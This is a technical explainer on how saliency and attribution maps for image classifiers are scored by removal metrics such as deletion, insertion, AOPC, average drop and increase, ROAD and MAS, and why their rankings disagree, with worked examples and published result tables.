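# ROAR, ROAD, average drop and increase, and insertion and deletion: how saliency maps are scored and why the scores disagree

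## What a saliency map claims and why it is hard to check

A saliency map gives each part of a model's input a score for how much that part mattered to one prediction. The parts are pixels or small square patches in a photograph, and words in a sentence. Software usually shows a photograph's scores as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers also call saliency maps attribution maps, and they call the procedures that produce them attribution methods. Dozens of these methods have appeared over the last decade, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

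Anyone relying on a map therefore needs a way to tell whether it is good, and most tests work by removal. The tester removes the parts of the input that the map scores highest, runs the model again and records how far its output falls. Insertion and deletion, average drop and average increase, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) and ROAD (Remove and Debias) are all removal metrics. They are still in use. *Saliency-R1* (2026), for example, applies deletion and insertion to maps for a vision-language model, which produces text about images.

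### Class probabilities

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a number, the class score, for every class it learned in training. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the work, has 1,000 classes in its usual form. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

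$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If a three-class classifier scores a picture 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a class is the model's confidence in it.

The probability a model assigns to "cat" can rise without any change in the cat score, because the dog score has fallen. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores for this reason. Removal metrics mostly use probabilities or accuracy, so changes in the scores of other classes also affect their results.

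### The main attribution methods

**Gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues produced one of the first saliency maps for a deep image classifier. In a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, and the map shows their absolute values. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. The map measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the pixel.

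*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input function, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaches 1 at $x = 1$, and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a gradient map would mark the only input as irrelevant.

**Input×Gradient** multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, that product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the model's output. But a pixel with value zero always gets a saliency of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if zero stands for black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

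**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$, usually a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient of the model's output $F$ with respect to pixel $i$, taken at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $b$ to $x$. The pixel scores sum to $F(x) - F(b)$, the difference between the model's output on the image and on the baseline. In the one-input example above, with a baseline of 0, the method gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the entire change in output.

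Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced **Guided Backpropagation** in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). The method alters the backward pass and produces sharp pictures. Many networks contain units that let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the method blocks the backward signal at such a unit if the unit's activation was negative in the forward pass or the signal is negative in the backward pass.

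**SmoothGrad** reduces the speckle in raw gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues make several noisy copies of the image, compute a gradient map for each and average the maps. The squared variant squares the gradients before averaging, and **VarGrad** takes the variance of the gradients. Gradients of opposite sign cancel only in SmoothGrad. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in one noisy copy and −2 in another, SmoothGrad gives 0, while the squared variant and VarGrad both give 4. In general, the squared variant equals VarGrad plus the square of the SmoothGrad value, so it is not surprising when the squared variant and VarGrad give similar results.

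**Grad-CAM** and other class activation maps use layers deeper in the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, produces stacks of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each record where a learned pattern occurs in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the last stack, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a grid of perhaps 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. The method generalises CAM, an earlier method that worked only for networks with a particular final layer. Later variants mostly change the weights. Score-CAM, for example, masks the image with each feature map and takes the map's weight from the resulting class score.

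**Attention maps** come from transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute attention weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other. Many vision transformers add a classification token, an extra element that the model uses to predict the class. A last-layer attention map shows the weights from that token to the patches, while attention rollout and related methods combine the weights of several layers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) stress in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that raw attention is not specific to any class. The map is the same whether it is used to explain the score for "cat" or for "dog", whereas a gradient method gives a separate map for each.

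### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cats by the grass around them. A map that highlights the grass is faithful, and useful because it exposes a fault in the model, but a test that compares the map with an outline of the cat would give it a low score.

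The opposite error is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. In a breast scan, the map may highlight the lesion even though changing that region barely affects the prediction. Poolpol and colleagues compared maps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. On the malignant scan they display, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion. But the methods scored differently when the researchers removed patches in the order each map gave and averaged the results over the test set. Lower scores are better, and they ranged from 0.336 for the best methods to 0.447 for the worst, compared with 0.512 for a random order. Maps that a radiologist might find equally acceptable can therefore score very differently on such a test.

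Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, which erased everything it had learned, and Guided Backpropagation still produced much the same maps. Fel reproduced the experiment and describes the suspicion it raised, that some methods mostly trace contours. An outline of a cat looks like a good explanation of "cat" even when it comes from a network that has learned nothing.

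### Why there is no answer key

Saliency maps are hard to check because there is no known correct map to compare them with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to the model would not need a method to estimate it. Smilkov and colleagues instead inspected 200 random images and judged whether the highlights lay on the object. This tests only whether a map looks plausible. Comparing maps with human-drawn boxes around objects has the same defect, since the surroundings may legitimately contribute. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, mention a photograph of a butterfly in which the leaf under it also received a high score.

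One exception is a protocol for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey describe. Researchers plant a word that gives away the label in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. This provides a known correct answer, but only for the planted word.

Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle what the right scores are. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and then change to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs, gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that a preference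 between the two methods seems "somewhat subjective". The dispute is over what "important" should mean, and there is a similar one over what would count as a model's rationale, the grounds on which it reached its prediction.

### Testing by removal

Removal metrics test a saliency map against the model's own behaviour because there is no ground truth for which pixels the model relies on. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should damage the prediction more than removing others.

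The tester can remove the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), in which case a good map makes the output fall fast, or the least relevant first (LeRF), in which case a good map keeps the output high for as long as possible. A map can do well in one order and poorly in the other. In a photograph of two dogs, a map that marks only one of them may do well under LeRF, because the model can still recognise a dog from that one alone, but poorly at the start of MoRF, because the second dog is still there.

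A high score is good in some published results and bad in others. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports ROAD in both orders on satellite images of burn scars, where low scores are good if the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) and high scores are good if the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), "pixel deletion" starts with the least relevant pixels, so a high score is good, the reverse of the usual deletion metric. *H-Sets* (2026) removes the most relevant pixels first, but a high score is still good because it reports the average fall in the output instead of the output that remains.

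A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel also means choosing a replacement value, called the fill. The fill can be black, the mean colour, a blur, noise or an estimate from neighbouring pixels, which statisticians call imputation. Transformers also allow attention masking, which leaves the removed patch out of the model's computation altogether.

The choice of fill can decide the result. When Poolpol and colleagues filled patches with a "black" value darker than anything in their test scans, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, almost the same as a random order at 0.355. With attention masking, the gap was much wider, at 0.336 and 0.512. The Grad-CAM maps were the same both times, so the test was measuring the fill as well as the map. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of test scans, so the exact numbers may not carry over to better models. The general worry is distribution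 shift. A model trained on intact pictures may fail on a picture with missing patches because it is unlike the training pictures, whatever the patches contained. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to deal with this.

### Comparing two rankings

A removal metric applied to several attribution methods yields a ranking of them, and two metrics often yield two rankings. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of method $i$,

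$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If one metric ranks four methods 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, every rank difference is 1 in size, so the squares sum to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

The two metrics rank different methods first, even though their correlation looks fairly high. Of the 24 possible orderings of four items, 5 have a correlation of 0.6 or more with any given ranking, so correlations over a handful of methods deserve some suspicion.

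The same formula can compare two maps of one input, using pixels or words in place of methods. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, studied six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The metrics in outline

Average drop and average increase, unlike the others, involve no step-by-step removal. The tester multiplies the image by the map, so that low-scoring parts go dark, and compares the model's confidence before and after. The usual abbreviations are AD and AI, and in the pair AI-AD the letters AI mean average increase, never artificial intelligence. The metrics compare as follows:

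| Metric | What the tester removes | Fill | New training? | What the tester measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Most relevant pixels first | Usually a constant such as black | No | Area under the curve of class probability | Lower |
| Insertion | Everything at the start; the most relevant pixels return first | Blank or blurred starting image | No | Area under the curve of class probability | Higher |
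| Average drop (AD) | Low-scoring parts, by dimming | Black, by degrees | No | Mean percentage fall in confidence, with rises counting as zero | Lower |
| Average increase (AI) | Low-scoring parts, by dimming | Black, by degrees | No | Percentage of images on which confidence rises | Higher |
| ROAR | Most relevant pixels, in training and test images alike | Mean colour | Yes | Test accuracy of the new model | Lower |
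| ROAD, MoRF | Most relevant pixels first | Noisy estimate from neighbouring pixels | No | Accuracy | Lower |
| ROAD, LeRF | Least relevant pixels first | Noisy estimate from neighbouring pixels | No | Accuracy | Higher |

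## Deletion and insertion curves (2015 to 2018)

### Pixel flipping

Deletion curves began as a check on one attribution method. In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back from the network's output one layer at a time. Each unit divides the score it receives among the units below it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixel scores should add up to the class score. To test the maps, Bach and colleagues used images whose pixels had only two states. They flipped pixels chosen using the map and tracked the classifier's output.

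In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced flipping with a more general procedure, which they called region perturbation, because a colour pixel has no opposite state. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the squares with random colours, most relevant first. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They used 5,040 photographs from ImageNet and 5,040 from each of two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places.

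Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares have been removed, $f$ is the classifier's output for the class, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. The formula averages the fall in output over the steps. A map that ranks the important squares first makes the output fall early, so a higher AOPC means a better map.

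Samek and colleagues compared LRP with gradient maps and with deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's layers in reverse and keeps only positive signals. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. The classifier used there had been trained on MIT Places, where the gradient maps did beat a random order, at least over the first steps. The researchers suspected that gradients are unreliable on images unlike the training data.

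All five researchers had also worked on LRP. They correctly point out that the test doesn't use LRP's rule about preserving the total, but they also chose the competing methods and the settings. As a second sign of quality, they compared the file sizes of the heatmaps, on the view that a good map is sparse and free of noise, though file size doesn't measure what the model relied on. LRP again did best, with an average of 154 kilobytes on SUN397 against 183 for gradient maps.

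In an appendix, Samek and colleagues used LRP maps to compare four fills on SUN397: uniform random colours, random colours drawn to match the colour statistics of photographs, the average colour at that position, and a blur. A good fill should remove the evidence for the class when it covers relevant squares and preserve it when it covers irrelevant ones, so they measured the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. Both random fills produced a much wider gap than the other two. With the blur, the MoRF curve was nearly flat because the network could still recognise the scene. But random colours also look least like a photograph, and a fill that removes more information tends to take the image further from those the network was trained on.

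### The deletion and insertion procedures

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its usual form. RISE is an attribution method that needs no access to the network's internals. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, each made from a coarse 7 by 7 grid of visible and hidden cells, and runs the network on every masked copy. A pixel's score is the average class probability over the copies in which that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement of where the evidence is.

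The deletion test runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the saliency map.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
3. Set the $N$ highest-ranked remaining pixels to a constant, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. Lower is better.

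The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image. At each step the tester restores the original values of the next $N$ pixels, highest-ranked first, until the image is complete. The score is again the area under the curve, and higher is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels onto a blurred canvas because pixels on a plain canvas form a shape with sharp edges, which can itself suggest a class. The classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon, for example. Blurring the canvas softens the edges, and it also raised the scores of every method they tried. For deletion they used a constant fill, because blurring small regions hardly lowers the probability, since a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Their algorithm sets deleted pixels to zero, which is the mean colour if the software has already subtracted the mean from the image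 and black if it has not. Later researchers describe the standard deletion fill as either black or grey.

The first published scores are for ImageNet photographs and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The sliding-window method covers one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time and records how much the probability falls. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

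| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The four columns rank the methods in the same order, so the table showed no sign that the two tests might conflict. Some gaps are small. On VGG16, RISE beat LIME at deletion by 0.003, while RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also has a built-in advantage, at least on insertion, because it scores a pixel by how high the class score stays when that pixel is visible and much of the image is hidden, which is close to what insertion measures.

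ResNet50 has better insertion scores but worse (higher) deletion scores, although Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. A network that still gives the correct class a high probability when much of the image is missing will tend to have larger areas under both curves, whatever the map, so scores from different networks are hard to compare.

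### A four-patch example

Suppose an image has only four patches, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. Maps A and B rank the patches differently. The tester removes one patch at a time:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Both curves start at 0.90 and end at 0.05, because every order begins with the intact image and ends with the same blank one. For the area, take the average of each neighbouring pair of values and then the average of those four numbers. For map A that is

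$$\frac{0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075}{4} \approx 0.32$$

and for map B

$$\frac{0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.125}{4} \approx 0.52$$

Lower is better, so A ranks above B. A also ranks above B on AOPC, 0.55 to 0.39, where higher is better because the formula measures the area above the curve.

The score also depends on where the tester stops. After two patches the areas, averaged over the removed half, are 0.53 and 0.78. If the two curves crossed later, stopping early could reverse the ranking. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies go through all the pixels but some use only the first 3.6, 30 or 50 percent. Deletion scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same network and images.

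### The effect of the fill

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, scored the same maps on insertion from a blurred start and from a grey start. Among the methods was their own, which learns a mask for each image. The mask must keep the class probability high when pixels from another photograph replace everything outside it. A smoothing penalty can keep the mask from breaking up into specks. These are their insertion scores for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 network:

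| Map | Blurred start | Grey start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, no smoothing | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Learned mask, smoothing | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The order of the methods is the same in both columns, and it was also the same on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gaps between methods do change. The two versions of the learned mask are 0.06 apart with the blur and 0.25 apart with grey. A random map scores 0.31 when starting from the blurred photograph, presumably because the photograph still gives the network a good deal of useful information.

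Only the unsmoothed mask scores higher with grey, and that result may be misleading. Gupta and colleagues showed that a mask can create evidence for a class the model had rejected, and that smoothing makes such masks harder to produce. On one photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, but a mask fitted to "frog" gave that class an insertion area of about 0.71. Every visible pixel came from the bird photograph, so the positions of the grey pixels must have supplied part of the signal. The same effect may have contributed to the 0.92 in the table.

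Averages over many images can also hide changes in the ranking on single images. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) ranked three kinds of map on ImageNet photographs, first with the usual fills and then with random values. The maps were plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a variant of Integrated Gradients, chosen because they look very different from one another. For a ResNet-101 network, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.50 for insertion and 0.37 for deletion. On RESISC45, a collection of aerial and satellite scenes, the correlation for insertion was only 0.06, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. The rankings would probably have agreed less if the maps had been more similar.

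Changing the fill can also shift the overall level of the scores. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) used a blur for deletion as well as insertion, against the advice of Petsiuk and colleagues. It reported a deletion score of 0.31 for Grad-CAM on ResNet50, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.12 with a constant fill. The two groups used different samples of ImageNet photographs, but that can hardly account for so large a gap, and one would expect a higher score with a blur if blurred pixels still carry information.

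### Why the two tests conflict

If insertion and removal use the same blank image, insertion is equivalent to removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), run backwards. For example, an image with only the top ten pixels inserted is identical to one with all pixels except the top ten removed. The area under the insertion curve is therefore the same as the area under the LeRF curve. Deletion uses the opposite order and removes the most relevant pixels first. Its score need not agree with the insertion score, because the pixels a model cannot do without may differ from the pixels that are enough for it.

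The conflict is plain in the scores that Englebert and colleagues report for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with 224 pixels changed at each of 224 steps:

| Method | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
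| RISE | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Sliding window | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score on both networks and nearly the worst insertion score, while the sliding window did the opposite. Englebert and colleagues think gradient methods get good deletion results almost automatically, because they mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and deletion measures how far the output moves when those pixels change. The poor insertion scores show that the marked pixels are not enough for the network to recognise the class.

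Scores also depend on how coarse or fine the map is. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found a similar split on ImageNet. RISE scored best on insertion, with 0.50 against 0.28 for LRP, but LRP did better than RISE on deletion, with 0.014 against 0.044. RISE builds its maps from large smooth cells, while LRP scores single pixels, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes the pattern to this difference. Inserting pixels in the order given by a spread-out map brings in useful secondary detail along with the main object, so the probability climbs quickly. Sharp maps do better on deletion. On MNIST's small handwritten digits, the survey found almost no difference between the two methods on either test.

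Speckle alone may lower, and so improve, a map's deletion score. Gupta and colleagues also tested a map of random noise. On CIFAR-10 it had the best deletion score, 0.26, ahead of SmoothGrad at 0.31 and Input×Gradient at 0.32. On ImageNet it scored 0.13, level with the smoothed mask but behind Input×Gradient at 0.10 and SmoothGrad at 0.08. Removing scattered pixels probably damages every part of the picture, while removing one solid patch leaves the rest intact. Gupta and colleagues concluded that they could learn little about the quality of the maps from deletion. A deletion score is hard to interpret without the score of a random order for comparison, ideally one with the same grain.

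Some researchers still prefer deletion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argues that the first steps largely determine both scores, and that these steps stay close to the real photograph in deletion but to an arbitrary blank or blurred image in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* makes the same argument. It is reasonable, because a network's behaviour on nearly intact photographs is closer to what the map is supposed to explain. But both papers propose rivals to RISE, which does very well on insertion. In the 2021 paper, RISE scored 0.546 on insertion for one network, while the best version of the new method scored 0.370.

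Another response is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as Englebert and colleagues do. On VGG16, this puts Integrated Gradients (0.31) well below Grad-CAM (0.40). On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients comes out just ahead, at 0.36 to 0.35, even though its insertion score is still far lower. Subtracting hides the disagreement between the two scores, which is more informative than the combined number. Englebert and colleagues concede that one map may be unable to show both kinds of importance. In a picture of a crane, the version of their method that hides pixels gave more weight to the hook, and the version that reveals them to the mast and jib.

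### Order without size

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Suppose two maps rank the four patches of the earlier example in map A's order, but one gives them scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the other gives 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Both maps have a deletion area of 0.32, even though a reader would take the first to mean that one patch dominates and the second to mean that all four matter about equally.

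Walker and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score leaves the curves unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same. Their proof also covers two related insertion tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, which add pixels in groups of growing size and record either the class probability or whether the prediction is correct. The same reasoning applies to any other change that keeps the order.

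Their repair is Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). It compares two curves. The first is the usual probability curve, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The second, the density response, gives the share of the map's total score that belongs to the pixels inserted so far:

$$\text{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |A_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |A_i|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of the $i$-th pixel or group in the ranking, and $N$ is now the number of steps. For deletion, the density response is one minus this share. The penalty at each step is the distance between the two curves. MAS subtracts the area of the penalty from the insertion score and adds it to the deletion score, so a mismatch always makes the result worse.

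In the four-patch example, the rescaled probabilities are 1, 0.53, 0.18, 0.06 and 0. The steep scores give a nearly identical density response of 1, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, so the penalty is about 0.015. The flat scores give a density response of 1, 0.72, 0.46, 0.22 and 0, and the penalty is about 0.16. Before a final rescaling, the deletion score is 0.33 for the steep map and 0.48 for the flat one, so the steep map now scores better.

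Walker and colleagues compared MAS with the older tests on ImageNet and RESISC45, using ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. Adding a constant to the maps changed every MAS score but none of the older scores. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how consistently each test ranked three kinds of map across images. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, MAS raised alpha from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion and from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion. MAS was also less sensitive to the fill. The rank correlation between deletion with black and deletion with random values rose from 0.37 to 0.68, although for insertion it rose only from 0.50 to 0.55. They summarise the gains as four times the sensitivity to changes in the map, twice the consistency and 1.6 times the stability under a change of fill.

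These gains do not establish that MAS picks out the more faithful map. In their main illustration, a photograph of a warplane, ordinary insertion gave 0.992 to a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients and 0.975 to Guided Backpropagation. MAS subtracted penalties of 0.183 and 0.067, which reversed the order by reducing the scores to 0.809 and 0.908. Walker and colleagues present this as the correct result because the Guided Backpropagation map is cleaner, and they report that this method consistently scored higher on MAS than the other two. Yet Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, so the consistent ranking may reflect clean outlines rather than faithfulness. The rule behind MAS, that a pixel's score should be proportional to the change it causes in the output, is also a choice. That change depends on which pixels are already visible,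 so the same pixel can cause a large rise early in the sequence and almost none later.

### Use in 2026

Researchers still routinely report these curves. For example, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), a variant of Grad-CAM for brain scans and photographs, measures faithfulness with deletion and insertion. It omits average drop and average increase because other researchers had found a flaw in them. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also rely on perturbation tests, along with the FunnyBirds benchmark.

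New methods increasingly use the same operation as the tests. *ConEx* weights each visual concept in its map by the relative fall in class probability when the concept's region is set to zero. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds the insertion and deletion metrics to the training objective. Good scores from such methods are less surprising than good scores from a method that never used removal, and are weaker evidence that the map would do well on a different kind of test.

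The usual caveat is distribution shift, since the altered images differ from those the model was trained on. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call perturbation metrics imperfect for this reason, and they add a test with randomised weights to detect maps that hardly depend on the model. Englebert and colleagues had already warned that a blurred fill does not solve the problem. They call looking at the maps the "golden standard" and say the scores should never replace it. That advice brings back the human judgement that Petsiuk and colleagues had set out to remove, along with the risk of preferring a plausible map to a faithful one. Retraining the model on the altered images, as Hooker and colleagues proposed, addresses the shift directly, but it means testing a different model.

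## Average drop and average increase (2018)

Deletion and insertion run the model again at every step, while average drop (AD) and average increase (AI) need only two runs per image. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced both scores to test its method of the same name, a variant of Grad-CAM. In Grad-CAM, a pattern that occupies only a few cells of a feature map gets a small weight and may fade from the result. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and weights them so that small patterns also show up. It was meant to cover whole objects, and to cover every object when a photograph contains several of one class.

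### How the scores work

The tester stretches the map to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies each pixel by its value. A pixel with value 1 stays as it was, one with 0.5 becomes half as bright, and one with 0 turns black. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in the class on the full image $i$, and $o_i$ its confidence on the masked copy. Over $N$ images,

$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,p_i-o_i)}{p_i} \qquad \text{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[o_i>p_i]$$

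The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. Three images are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Image | Full image, $p$ | Masked image, $o$ | Drop | Increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | No |

The average drop is 25/3, or 8.3 percent, and the average increase is one image in three, or 33.3 percent. A lower drop and a higher increase are better.

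Chattopadhay and colleagues expected confidence to fall on most images, because masking removes context, but to fall less when the map showed more of the relevant parts. They also expected it to rise on some images, where the context had been distracting. Neither score depends on the size of a rise, so both would stay the same if the masked confidence on image 2 were 0.501 instead of 0.7.

On ImageNet photographs, with the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.84 percent against 46.56 for Grad-CAM, and an average increase of 17.05 percent against 13.42. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller collection, Grad-CAM++ had the lower drop, 19.53 percent against 28.54, but Grad-CAM had the higher increase, 21.43 percent against 18.96, so the two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders. Chattopadhay and colleagues nevertheless took the VOC results as further support for their method.

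Grad-CAM++ may have had a lower drop simply because its maps preserved more of the image. Chattopadhay and colleagues compared the maps with boxes around the objects and found that Grad-CAM++ generally gave objects higher values than Grad-CAM did. A map with higher values darkens the image less.

### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) present an extreme case of this weakness in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Their Fake-CAM sets every pixel of the map to 1 except the top-left one, which is 0. The map is the same for every image and class, so it explains nothing. The masked image is the original with a dark spot in one corner, where the object is unlikely to be.

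Poppi and colleagues scored it on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, next to real methods:

| Method | AD, VGG-16 | AD, ResNet-50 | AI, VGG-16 | AI, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 0.38 | 45.51 | 47.54 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 8.61 | 24.75 | 46.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 12.82 | 20.10 | 40.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 32.99 | 5.92 | 24.27 |

The formulas allow this because neither penalizes a map for showing too much. Average drop measures whether the visible part of the image is enough to keep the model's confidence from falling, and the whole image always is. The average increase is high because darkening an irrelevant corner raises the confidence slightly on some images and lowers it slightly on others, and a rise from 0.800 to 0.801 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.7. Such random changes would probably give an average increase a little under 50 percent,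 so a result of 45 percent is weak evidence for any map.

Fake-CAM beat the real methods on average drop for all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. They write that it also won on average increase for all six, but in their figures Score-CAM was ahead on two, with 47.93 to 43.98 on ResNet-101 and 47.70 to 42.43 on ResNeXt-101. The deletion test does penalize Fake-CAM, which scored 38 on ResNet-50, while the real maps scored between 13 and 18 (lower is better).

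In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023), Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues repeated the test on 50 photographs from another collection, Salicon. For Fake-CAM, they set the corner of a 7 by 7 grid to zero and stretched the grid to the size of the image. Its average drop was 0.00, the best of the nine methods.

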